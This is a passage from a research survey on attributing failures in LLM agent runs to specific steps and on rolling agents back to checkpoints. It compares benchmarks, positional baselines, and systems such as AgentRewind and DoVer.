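| Steps in the run | Runs | All-at-once | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64 to 129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130 to 172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173 to 220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221 to 728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

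All six methods did best on the shortest runs, but the length groups also differ in the kind of task. Runs from the web-browsing and customer-service sources average fewer than 60 steps, travel-planning runs average 166, and software-repair runs average 287. The steep fall in accuracy after the first row is therefore partly due to the change in task. The rise in RCTA's last row probably has a similar cause, since the software runs contain the instructions between agents that help RCTA most.

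The best evidence within single domains comes from Zhang and colleagues, who split each large source into thirds by the number of characters in the log. In travel planning, all-at-once reading found 10.1% of the errors in the shortest third, 2.2% in the middle third and 1.3% in the longest. In customer service, it found 38.9%, 8.3% and 11.1%. All six methods did worse on the longest third than on the shortest in both sources. In software repair, RCTA fell from 50.0% to 20.9%, but each third has only about 43 runs and some of the other methods did not decline. Web browsing showed no consistent pattern.

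The distance from the error to the end of the run had no consistent effect on accuracy. In travel planning, some methods did better on errors far from the end and others did worse. In customer service, all six methods did best at middle distances.

Within at least two kinds of task, accuracy is lower on longer logs, but this doesn't prove that length is the cause. An agent may produce a long log because the task is hard or because it made a confusing series of mistakes, and the runs in each of those two sources came from three different models. A cleaner experiment would insert or remove correct steps in the same runs, leave the error unchanged, and measure the same judge's accuracy on each version, but none of these studies did that.

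Length also affects how accuracy is measured. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a 10-step run, the median length in Who&When, and 0.7% of the time in a 145-step run, the median in LongRCA Bench. A tolerance of five steps covers at least half of a 10-step run wherever the error is, but at most 8% of a 145-step run. Labels probably become less reliable in longer runs too. In *TRAJDEBUG*'s benchmark of 486 failed runs, annotators agreed on the critical step with κ = 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and κ = 0.67 for software runs averaging 120. Subject and length vary together in this comparison too, so length may not explain the difference. Noisier labels would lower any judge's measured accuracy even if its skill stayed the same.

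### Rules that score well without reading the run

A rule that ignores what happened in a run can score well at locating errors if the labelled step tends to fall in the same place. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of failed runs by customer-service agents.

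Those three sets are part of Naagarajan and Streif's own collection, and the high scores result from how they labelled it. Most of these agents failed by stopping while the task could still have been completed. No step had made success impossible, so Naagarajan and Streif by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end of nearly every run. They also searched each failed run for a step that did make success impossible, by checking after each change to the database whether the correct actions could still reach the required final state. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had such a step. On those, the labels fell in the middle of the run and the best positional rule did little better than chance.

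The share of failures with a verifiable step depends heavily on the agent and the task. It ranged from 0% for one agent in airline customer service to 87.4% for another in telecoms support, and was 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified.

Positional rules do much worse on benchmarks that other groups labelled. Always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-crafted runs in Who&When, and always naming the first step is right for 16% of its algorithm-generated runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the best rule names the middle step and is right for 5% of runs. The 67% to 96% range therefore applies to one labelling convention, not to the field as a whole.

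Real methods score in the teens, so even a few per cent matters. Naagarajan and Streif propose to report the *positional lift*, L = Acc(method) − A_pos, where A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. They choose the rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that the choice doesn't inflate its score. Six of their 30 comparisons showed a statistically reliable lift, all on the mathematical solutions of ProcessBench. None of the methods they ran on agents' runs showed a reliable lift, although some published systems they did not run have a clear advantage over these rules. Published accuracies on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When range from 12.5% to 51.6%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step.

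A judge can also score low because it uses a different definition of the first error from the one behind the labels, even if it is able to find the labelled step. On two of the customer-service sets, a judge based on Mistral-Small-24B named the labelled step in 41% and 5% of the runs. After Naagarajan and Streif told it that the label for an unfinished task is the point where the agent gave up, the same model scored 85% and 31%.

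Rahman and colleagues state that no fixed guess succeeds on Traverse, because the first mistakes are spread over many positions. They did not test fixed guesses, but their published medians imply a minimum accuracy for the best one. In the science runs, half of the first mistakes come at steps 0, 1 or 2, so always naming the most common of those steps would be exactly right in at least 7 of the 38 runs (18%). Always naming step 2 would land within three steps of the label at least half of the time. In computer use, half of the first mistakes come at step 7 or earlier, so some fixed guess lands within three steps of the label in at least 25% of runs. The best fixed guess is guaranteed to be exactly right in only about 6% of computer-use runs and 3% of software engineering runs.

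The claim therefore holds up for exact matches in the two long domains, unless the mistakes cluster at a few positions in a way we can't see from the medians. The best judges very likely scored 26.8% and 32.3% by reading the runs. Claude Opus 4.6's 7.2% in software engineering is harder to distinguish from a lucky choice of one step to guess every time. The science scores and the scores with a three-step tolerance must be compared with a baseline that guesses by position alone before we can tell how much of them comes from skill.

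Role frequency is another shortcut besides position. LongRCA Bench also asks for the responsible role, and a rule that always names the role most often at fault in each source is right 40.3% of the time. All five existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse, at 19.0% to 27.5%, and only RCTA did better, at 51.1%. The rule has an unfair advantage because its frequencies come from the test set.

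Some methods deliberately use a step's position in the run when scoring it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes StepFinder, a classifier trained on step labels. Its scoring stage has a built-in expectation about where errors fall and a separate adjustment that lowers a step's score the later it comes. This is sensible if future runs fail in the same places. But the error labels fall at the end in the customer-service runs and early in many Who&When runs, so an expectation learned on one collection could lead a verifier to the wrong step on another.

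### Limits of a single labelled step

When scoring accepts only one step per run as correct, a judge that names a different error gets the same score as one that names a harmless step. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent records with every error marked, 81% of the records contain more than one error, and the average is four.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the first error in 56 of the 200 LongRCA-Mini runs was never correctly located by any combination of the six methods and four models. This gives a rough idea of how many labels may be beyond current methods. Some of those errors must be very hard to see, and others may carry a label that a second reader would not have chosen. RCTA's 24.1% accuracy is about three-fifths of the rate at which two human readers agreed on the exact step, which is a more useful comparison than 100%.

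Traverse's labels are more consistent, but its preprint is unfinished. The figure on run length is missing, and the preprint describes Traverse as a selection from a collection with 565 software-engineering runs, while the benchmark contains 600. The judges' scores come from complete tables and are probably close to right, since most of them match whole numbers of runs. The preprint still lacks the numbers needed to determine how much a trained verifier improves on those judges.

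## Going back to the faulty step and trying again

Language models could correct reasoning errors before they could reliably find them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately on 2,186 written solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically. People agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was, but the best of five models gave the right answer only 52.9% of the time. When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was and had it try again from that step, results improved on all five kinds of puzzle, and few correct answers became wrong.

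Only text had to be restored in that study, whereas an agent also needs its files and programs back.

### The procedure

Backtracking involves four operations:

1. Save checkpoints during the run. A checkpoint is a copy of the conversation and of the environment at one moment.
2. Choose the step k to undo.
3. Restore the conversation and the environment as they stood just before step k.
4. Let the agent act again from there.

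Checkpoints don't have to cover every step. Shen and colleagues saved a copy of the whole container every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. To reach a step in between, they started from the nearest earlier copy and re-ran the recorded commands. But a log of messages alone is not enough to restore a state, so *DoVer* couldn't use the published Who&When logs and had to run the tasks again with checkpoints switched on.

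Once the state is back, the agent needs a way to do better than last time:

- *Resampling* lets the same agent choose again with nothing changed, so its chance of success is V(hₖ₋₁).
- *Replacement* swaps the faulty action or instruction for a specific better one, which someone has to supply.
- *Feedback* adds a note about what went wrong and leaves the choice to the agent.

In the discount-code example, the agent's chance of success was 0.55 before step 3 and 0.20 after it adopted the wrong theory at that step. If it adopts that theory in half of its attempts, its chance of success when it avoids the theory is 0.90, because 0.55 = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.90. Resampling step 3 without a note therefore gives a 0.55 chance of success, while adding a note that reliably rules out the theory would raise it to about 0.90. A note with a wrong diagnosis could lower the chance below 0.55.

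Resampling works worst on an agent's habitual mistakes, because the agent will usually make them again.

### A published algorithm

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that carries out the whole procedure:

1. At each call to the language model, the system records a checkpoint dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), where cₜ is the conversation and sₜ is the state of the files in the agent's workspace.
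2. When the agent submits its work and the tests reject it, the feedback asks the agent whether to repair the current state or go back. The agent can also decide to go back at any other time.
3. If the agent is considering going back, a tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the model wrote there and which tool calls and file changes followed.
4. The agent picks a checkpoint dₖ and writes a note m for its earlier self, for example about a theory that turned out to be false. The system adds the note to those from previous rewinds: M ← M ∪ {m}.
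5. The system ends the current attempt, restores the files to sₖ and the conversation to cₖ, and inserts all the notes in M into the conversation.
6. The agent continues from there with new steps.

The system restores earlier outputs from its log and files from snapshots, so it never re-runs the steps it keeps and avoids the replay mismatches that Shen and colleagues encountered.

AgentRewind has no separate verifier, so at step 4 of its algorithm, the agent that made the mistake also decides where to return. A verifier like Scout could make that choice instead, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't test one.

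### How far to go back

After step t, an agent can continue, return to just before step k, or restart, which amounts to returning to before step 1. Suppose that the agent gets back the steps it has used since the point it returns to. Its chances of success are then V(hₜ), V(hₖ₋₁) and V(h₀). The further back it goes, the more work it has to repeat. Let w be the price of one repeated step, measured as the chance of success that the user would give up to avoid it. If the new attempt takes about as many steps as the discarded part, the options are worth

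- V(hₜ) for continuing,
- V(hₖ₋₁) − w(t − k + 1) for returning to before step k,
- V(h₀) − wt for restarting,

and the user should take the largest.

In the discount-code example, the agent submitted its work at step 8 and failed, so continuing is worth 0. Going back to just before step 5, the step a reader would label, is worth 0.20 − 4w. Going back to just before step 3, the decisive step, is worth 0.55 − 6w. Restarting is worth 0.60 − 8w.

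If w, the penalty per step, is zero, restarting is best. But restarting repeats two sound steps for a gain of only 0.05, so returning to before step 3 is better once w exceeds 0.025. When w is above about 0.09, it is better not to retry at all. Returning to before step 5 is never the best choice.

If forty more sound steps had come before the mistake, restarting would be the better choice only if w were below about 0.001.

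The refund of used steps matters a great deal here. The agent had a budget of ten steps and used eight. Without a refund, it would return to before step 3 with only two steps left, and the figure of 0.55 would no longer apply. Shen and colleagues don't assume a refund. Their *restart point* is the earliest step at which a fresh attempt with the remaining budget is better than continuing by some margin μ:

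t_r = min { t : R(x, B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ μ }.

A user who can raise the step limit has more time to decide, but still pays for the repeated steps.

Nobody knows these values for a new task. A verifier trained to flag the first wrong step gives only k, the position of that step, so the user still has to guess whether going back to it is worthwhile.

### What a wrong location costs

Suppose the user can keep retrying from the same checkpoint until the tests pass, and each attempt ends at step 8 like the original. The average number of steps per success is then the number of steps in one attempt divided by its chance of success:

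| Step the locator names | Chance of success from just before it | Steps per attempt | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 8 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 7 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 2 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | never succeeds |

Restarting from step 3, the exact location of the error, takes the fewest steps per success. Restarting one step too early adds less than one step per success, while restarting one step too late more than doubles the number of steps because the agent keeps the wrong theory.

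A user with an imprecise locator should therefore usually go back a little further than the step it picks. Suppose a locator picks step 3 half the time and step 4 the other half. Going back to exactly the step it picks gives an average chance of success of 0.375. Always going back one step further raises this to 0.575 but repeats one more step.

Going back too far can also lower the chance of success if the agent made a lucky discovery just before its mistake. In the lost-orders example, returning to before the poor fix at step 4 gives a 0.60 chance of success. Returning to before step 3 or restarting gives only 0.10, because the agent has to find the cause again. Even continuing from the poor fix is better, at 0.35. Giving the agent a note about the discovery when it goes back would remove most of this risk.

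Sometimes the best state to return to is a finished solution. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents, found five cases in which an agent produced exactly the reference solution partway through its run and later destroyed it. Saving the edits as checkpoints recovered all five. Picking the right checkpoint is harder without knowing the reference solution. A variant that relied on consensus instead of the reference solution raised GPT-5's success rate by 3.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

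### Results for AgentRewind

Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark called MettleBench, with 82 engineering tasks that each have between 5 and 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learns in plain words which requirement it failed first. A run ends when it succeeds or fails the same requirement five times in a row. They compared AgentRewind with continuing from the current state and with restarting from scratch with notes about earlier failures. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

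| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair part of Astropy, an astronomy library, and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones.

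When the agent continued, it made new broken files that didn't match the originals and finished with 9 of 10 requirements met. Restarting restored the original files but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. AgentRewind returned to just before the cataloguing program, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

The benchmark suits this kind of system well because its tasks involve many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a repository's history. The agent also learns what is wrong from the test results after each submission, feedback that a user with a new task usually can't give. Runs had no limit on steps or tokens, so the success rates don't show whether AgentRewind would also do better under a fixed limit. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind solved more tasks than restarting did, but the difference was not statistically significant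 after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.10).

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the gain was smaller. AgentRewind solved 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting with notes. Its lead over continuing works out to four tasks.

Zhuang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, starting from 50 runs in which continuing had already failed. They gave identical copies of each run's final state to two agents, one that could only continue and one that could also go back. Both agents knew that the run had failed repeatedly, and both had to try a different approach. The agent that could go back solved 30% of the tasks, and the other solved 8%. This comparison favoured going back because it included only runs in which continuing had already failed.

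Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no notes | 51.2% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

Two of the reduced versions did worse than continuing without going back, which solved 62.2%. If an agent's conversation is rolled back but its files are not, the agent acts on incorrect information about its workspace.

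The large effect of the notes may come partly from the setup. The agents ran at temperature 0, and without a note, an agent that returns to an earlier point reads the same text as before and will probably make the same choice. Almost any note might therefore help by breaking the repetition.

The notes made less difference in an experiment at temperature 1. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) restarted GPT-5.4 mini after 181 failed attempts to repair real Python bugs. A plain restart fixed the bug in 29.8% of cases. Adding information about the failure raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on its form, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The agent did no better with a lesson it had written about the failure than with a shortened transcript of the failed attempt.

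Ye and colleagues also ran the full test suites on the repairs that had passed the tests for the bug. Repairs by agents that had seen the earlier test output were more likely to break something else. The agents in these experiments restarted from scratch, so the results don't show how much a note helps an agent that returns to the middle of a run.

### Systems that edit the faulty step or give feedback

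AgentRewind leaves the diagnosis to the agent, whereas *DoVer* gives that job to a separate language model. It was built for teams of agents in which one, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others. The system works in four stages:

1. It splits the failed run into separate attempts wherever the orchestrator made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a language model names a suspected step and agent.
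3. A language model rewrites the orchestrator's instruction or plan at that point.
4. The system restores the checkpoint, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

With GPT-4o, 17.6% of the re-runs succeeded on the hand-crafted part of Who&When and 27.5% on easier questions from GAIA. A different team of agents succeeded in 49.0% of its re-runs on grade-school mathematics. Two methods that criticised and revised the work at the end of the run fixed none of 26 failed GAIA runs. Neither comparison re-ran the agents from the same checkpoint without an edit, so some of the successes may have come from trying again rather than from the diagnosis.

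An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to where it is made. The developers called a result inconclusive if the agents mostly didn't carry out the new instruction, which happened for 29% to 67% of the edits on the question-answering tasks. In one case, the edit told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead. After the developers added such a tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, the system could solve three of the inconclusive cases, which it couldn't have solved before no matter which step was edited.

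*AgentDebug* isolates the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. It raised task success by a relative 26% across a household game, a simulated shop and GAIA. An agent that started at 30% would gain about 8 percentage points, and one that started at 60% would gain about 16.

Feedback can also help an agent without returning it to an earlier state. SWE-PRM, a process reward model from 2025, monitors a coding agent during its run and gives it feedback on common problems, such as looping, exploring the same files again or failing to stop after solving the task. It raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified from 40.0% to 50.6%, at an added inference cost of as little as $0.20. Feedback based on a list of these problems worked better than unguided feedback or instructions to take a specific action.

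Rollback would add little when an agent is only repeating itself, because the agent can stop without undoing anything. But if an agent has already damaged a file, feedback can only prompt it to repair the damage, and the wrong reasoning stays in its conversation history.

### Repeating work after a failed call

When a tool times out or a server rejects a request, the program running the agent can immediately identify the failed step. Researchers can use these failures to compare ways of recovering without relying on a separate method to find the faulty step.

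In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) injected one such failure into each run on tasks that the agent normally solved, and compared four responses. *Restart* begins the task again. *Resume* keeps everything and adds an error message. *Grounded resume* also tells the agent the current state of the tools it was using. *Rollback* restores the conversation and tools to the beginning of the user request that the failure interrupted.

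They measured the energy used per correctly finished task, counting the energy of failed runs too. If a run uses energy S before the failure and R on average afterwards, and succeeds with probability p, then

J = (S + R) / p.

These are the results for Qwen3 30B after a tool error late in the run:

| Response | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 of 30 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
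| Resume | 24 of 30 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |
| Grounded resume | 26 of 30 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Rollback | 27 of 30 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |

Resuming used the least energy per run, but it failed more often than rollback, so it used more energy per correct run. That difference was well within the variation between tasks. Rollback had a larger advantage over restarting, about 20% after late tool failures, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

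Panigrahy and colleagues also derived the condition under which restarting takes less energy per success than resuming:

S < (p_R / p_K − 1) E + (p_R / p_K) Δ.

p_R and p_K are the chances of success after restarting and resuming, respectively, E is the energy of a complete new attempt, and Δ is the extra energy that resuming uses beyond the unfinished work. If both succeed equally often and resuming uses no extra energy, the right side is 0 and restarting is never the better choice.

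The results fit this condition. When the agent failed early, it had used only 160 to 270 joules. Restarting then used 22% less energy per success than resuming, and succeeded in 112 of 120 runs, compared with 91 of 120 for resuming. When the agent failed late, it had used 670 to 760 joules, and resuming used 24% less energy per success than restarting.

The best response also depends on the model. After late tool failures, resuming worked better than the alternatives for two other models, which usually recovered without repeating anything.

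In these experiments, the agent had done nothing wrong before the call failed, so its earlier reasoning was worth keeping. In a smaller test that came closer to the problem of a faulty step, Panigrahy and colleagues inserted early wrong actions that the tools accepted without an error message. Agents that resumed finished correctly in 3 of 13 runs, compared with 12 of 13 for agents that restarted. The counts leave out runs in which the agent corrected itself, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Without a warning, an agent tends to build on the wrong action.

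### Actions that a checkpoint can't undo

Returning to a checkpoint restores only what was saved in it. AgentRewind covers the files in the agent's workspace, so it can bring back a file that the agent deleted there. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services, or restore the state of programs running outside the workspace.

Even inside the workspace, the snapshots skip files that hold secrets, so a rewind leaves those files as they are. The snapshots also skip the history of a git repository at the top level of the workspace. A rewind returns the repository's files to their earlier versions, but its history still contains the agent's later commits. Only 2 of the 82 MettleBench tasks had this problem, but a developer whose agents work directly in a repository would run into it all the time.

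Going back after sending an e-mail also creates the risk that the agent will send another, because the restored conversation has no record of the first. An agent could issue a second refund in the same way. Shen and colleagues ran their containers without network access, which rules out such repeats in coding tasks but isn't an option for an agent that answers customers.

A safer system would keep a list of outside actions through every rewind and add it to the agent's notes after each return. The decision rule also needs to change. If an agent makes a mistake at step 9 and sends an e-mail at step 12, its chance of success after returning to before step 9 is no longer V(h₈), because it now also has to deal with the e-mail. The user has to estimate the chance of success from this new situation and subtract any harm already done. If the e-mail itself contained the mistake, the best response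 may be to continue and send a correction.

A system could instead hold e-mails and refunds until the run ends or a person approves them, though this doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue. Checking every action in advance can also make an agent solve fewer tasks. When Zhuang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter safety model review every action and block those it judged unsafe, GPT-5.4 solved 34.1% of the MettleBench tasks, compared with 62.2% without the reviews. The safety model flagged some edits that a rewind could easily have reversed, so it would make more sense to review only the actions that a checkpoint can't undo.

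## Whether acting on the located step rescues the run

AgentRewind's results show that going back can work, but not how much of the gain comes from going back to the right step. Two preprints from October 2026 test this more directly. Shen and colleagues tracked a coding agent's chance of success during failed runs and checked whether it fell at the steps that judges marked as the first mistake. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, asked models to pick one step of a failed run and supply a better action, then let the original agent continue from there. The results seem to conflict, since restarting the task at the judges' marks did slightly more harm than good, while the best model's corrections rescued about half of the failed runs.

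### Success curves for 47 failed runs

Shen and colleagues studied an agent that ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in a minimal scaffold called mini-swe-agent. Of their 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks, they kept the 21 that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. They excluded tasks that the agent almost never solved, and tasks that it almost always solved, where a failure is a rare accident. The 21 tasks yielded 47 failed runs that could be replayed exactly.

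For each run, they let the agent continue eight times from points five or ten steps apart. They then added continuations where the success rate seemed to fall, up to 32 from the same point. A continuation counted as a success if it passed SWE-bench's own tests.

The chance of success usually fell sharply early in the run. The decisive step, where the prefix value fell most, came a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The point of no return came a median of six steps after that decisive step.

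Even so, the decisive step is hard to identify reliably. In the 30 gradual failures, several falls are of similar size, so any of them could be decisive. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the fitted curves, it picked the correct step in only 28% of simulations and came within three steps in 47%. They consider the point of no return more reliable.

### What happened to the success rate at the marked steps

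Four OpenAI judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) were run on the 47 runs with the Traverse prompt. They marked a step 162 times and returned "no mistake" 26 times. Shen and colleagues then ran at least 16 continuations from just before each marked step and 16 from just after it.

The success rate did not fall at 107 of the 162 marks (66%), and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 9. Only 7 marks matched the decisive step, while 67 came before it and 88 after it. Of those 88, 43 came after the point of no return, when the success rate had almost no room left to fall.

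Some of this is noise. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 0.35 to 0.25 would look like no fall about a third of the time, so the 107 marks probably include some small losses. A fall from 0.35 to 0.05 would look like no fall only about 2% of the time, so the marks can't include many large losses. Because the procedure often misses the decisive step, even a perfect locator would agree with the procedure far less than 100% of the time.

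Shen and colleagues therefore propose a more forgiving score, the *value captured* by a mark at step m:

VCₖ(m) = max(0, V(hₘ₋₁₋ₖ) − V(hₘ₊ₖ)) / (V(h₀) − V(h_T)),

where T is the last step. This is the share of the run's total loss that falls within k steps of the mark. In the discount-code example, with k = 1, a mark at step 3 captures (0.60 − 0.20)/0.60, or 67% of the loss. A mark at step 5, the step that a reader would choose, captures 25%.

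On the real runs, the two GPT-6 judges captured 0.16 of the loss within one step, compared with 0.09 for GPT-5.5, 0.05 for o3 and 0.04 for a random step. The best judges therefore did much better than chance but still missed most of the loss.

Scoring by value captured also changes which locator ranks first. GPT-6 Luna, a small model included for contrast, agreed most with the judges from other model families but came fourth by value captured. The two GPT-6 judges captured the most value but agreed less with the judges from other families. A benchmark that took the judges' majority as the right answer would have ranked Luna first.

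These judges are language models from one company, so Shen and colleagues also had a human software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 mark 30 of the failed runs, using pages that showed only the task and the steps. Among the marks they could check, the success rate did not fall at 5 of the human's 10 or at 9 of Claude's 12. The human's marks captured 0.14 of the loss. One reader and ten marks are weak evidence, but careful human reading doesn't seem to remove the mismatch.

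### Restarting the task when a judge marks a mistake

A mark could still be useful if it came early enough to leave steps for another attempt. Shen and colleagues evaluated a rule that stops the run after the marked step and restarts the task with the remaining budget. They estimated its success from the agent's eight original attempts at each task. Because the rule can also stop runs that would have succeeded, they showed the judges ten successful runs, called *decoys*, without identifying them as successful.

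| When the rule restarts | Failed runs restarted | Success on the failed runs | Success on all runs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 47 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| At the measured restart point | 30 of 47 | 0.29 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| At the point of no return | 47 of 47 | 0.20 | 0.53 | +0.09 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's mark | 46 of 47 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's mark | 46 of 47 | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
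| At GPT-5.5's mark | 36 of 47 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| At o3's mark | 34 of 47 | 0.12 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Always after step 10 | 47 of 47 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.07 |

Restarting at the judges' marks lowered overall success. On failed runs, the GPT-6 judges' marks did slightly better than the measured restart point, but both judges also marked a mistake in 8 of the 10 decoys, and restarting those runs threw away successes. GPT-5.5 and o3 flagged only 4 and 3 decoys, but they marked failed runs late, after 39 and 44 steps on average, which left too little budget for a new attempt.

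The comparison also favours the measured restart point. Shen and colleagues had no curves for successful runs, so they assumed that a rule based on measured values would never restart one. If GPT-6.1 Sol's marks had also been exempt from restarting successful runs, they would have gained about as much as the measured restart point did. Its losses come from failing to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is a detection problem.

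The assumption can't hold for 13 of the 30 runs with a restart point, because their restart point is step 0. The agent has done nothing by then, so a run that will fail looks exactly like one that will succeed. By the preprint's estimates, these 13 runs account for more than two-fifths of the 0.29. The gain of 0.13 therefore overstates what any rule that has to decide during the run could achieve.

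To measure the benefit more directly, Shen and colleagues restarted the agent online eight times for each of the 30 runs, with the budget that remained at the restart point. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and 26% for continuing. In 13 runs the restart point was 0, which makes restarting the same as continuing, and 26% of the restarts succeeded, against an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, 49% of the restarts succeeded, against an estimated 25% for continuing. Restarting at a well-chosen moment helps, but finding that moment took hundreds of continuations per run.

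The second agent, Qwen3.5-9B, is weaker and solved 34% of its original attempts. Across 60 of its failed runs, the success rate did not drop at 63% of the steps the judges marked. Restarting at the measured point raised the success rate by 0.05, while restarting at a judge's mark lowered it by 0.03 to 0.13. But on the failed runs alone, restarting at the GPT-6 judges' marks led to success rates of 0.24 and 0.26, compared with 0.11 for the measured point. This agent also ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, so drops in its success rate reflect both mistakes and a shrinking step budget.

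### A restart is not a return to the marked step

All of these figures describe full restarts. When a run that is going to fail is restarted from the beginning, the position of the marked step matters only because it determines how many steps are left. The best step to mark would therefore be step 1 of every failed run, wherever the mistake was. This is why restarting after step 10, whatever had happened, did better on the failed runs than any judge.

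Backtracking also keeps the work done before the marked step, which can matter a lot, as in one of the runs, on the Python library requests. At step 24 the agent decided that a security fix in Python explained a proxy failure, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea. Its success rate fell from 6 of 16 continuations to 2 of 24. Both GPT-6 judges marked step 24.

The estimated value of a full restart after step 25 was 0, because neither of the agent's two successful attempts at the task had finished within the 75 steps that remained. An agent put back just before step 25, with the steps given back, would succeed about 38% of the time. Going back to the step the GPT-6 judges marked would put the agent one step earlier, possibly before it had formed the wrong idea. The judges get no credit for this under the restart rule.

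### One step and one replacement action

Canale and Soulis asked a model to repair the run itself. They built OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which an agent looks up orders, issues refunds, adjusts stock and e-mails customers. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated refund policy, a second customer with the same name or a memo that changes promised delivery dates. The hardest level also puts some information in images. A program compares the final state of the shop with the correct one, down to the cent.

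The agents were small models, and two-thirds of the failed runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They also restored each run to its first irreversible action five times, each time letting the agent repeat that action and continue. If more than one of the five continuations succeeded, they discarded the run. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

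A diagnosing model then read the whole run and returned one step number and one replacement action. It was told that the run had failed but not why. The program re-executed the actions before that step, checked that every output matched the record exactly, carried out the replacement and let the same agent finish by itself. The program removed any explanatory text from the replacement so that the diagnosing model couldn't pass instructions to the agent.

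Some of these continuations would have succeeded without any help. Canale and Soulis therefore also replayed the agent's original action at the same step, five times, and subtracted its success rate:

causal repair = (success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action).

Repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success in 27.7% of the continuations. Without subtracting this rate, the score would include successes that the diagnosing model didn't cause.

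The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of +51.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 was last at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the order means little. Canale and Soulis also ran the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting. Raising it for Haiku increased its score to +47.4, which would have put it fourth. They estimate that it would take about 84 failures to distinguish two models whose scores differ by ten points.

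In one late-delivery task, the success of a repair depended heavily on the exact step. The agent had sent the customer an incomplete e-mail at step 43. Nine of the 13 models replaced that e-mail, and four or five of each model's five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the original e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. Three of five succeeded after the original refund, so the model's causal repair was −60 points.

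For 5 of the 62 failures, no model repaired the run. Runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete e-mail were easy to repair, with an average repair of +73.5 points. Runs in which the checker found three or more kinds of violation averaged +13.4, probably because one action can't fix several separate mistakes.

### Whether position or agreement is enough

A locator that always names the last step scores well on Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service benchmarks. Always choosing the last step worked less well in Canale and Soulis's test. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step but let it choose the action, its causal repair dropped from +45.2 to +28.1 (p = 0.004).

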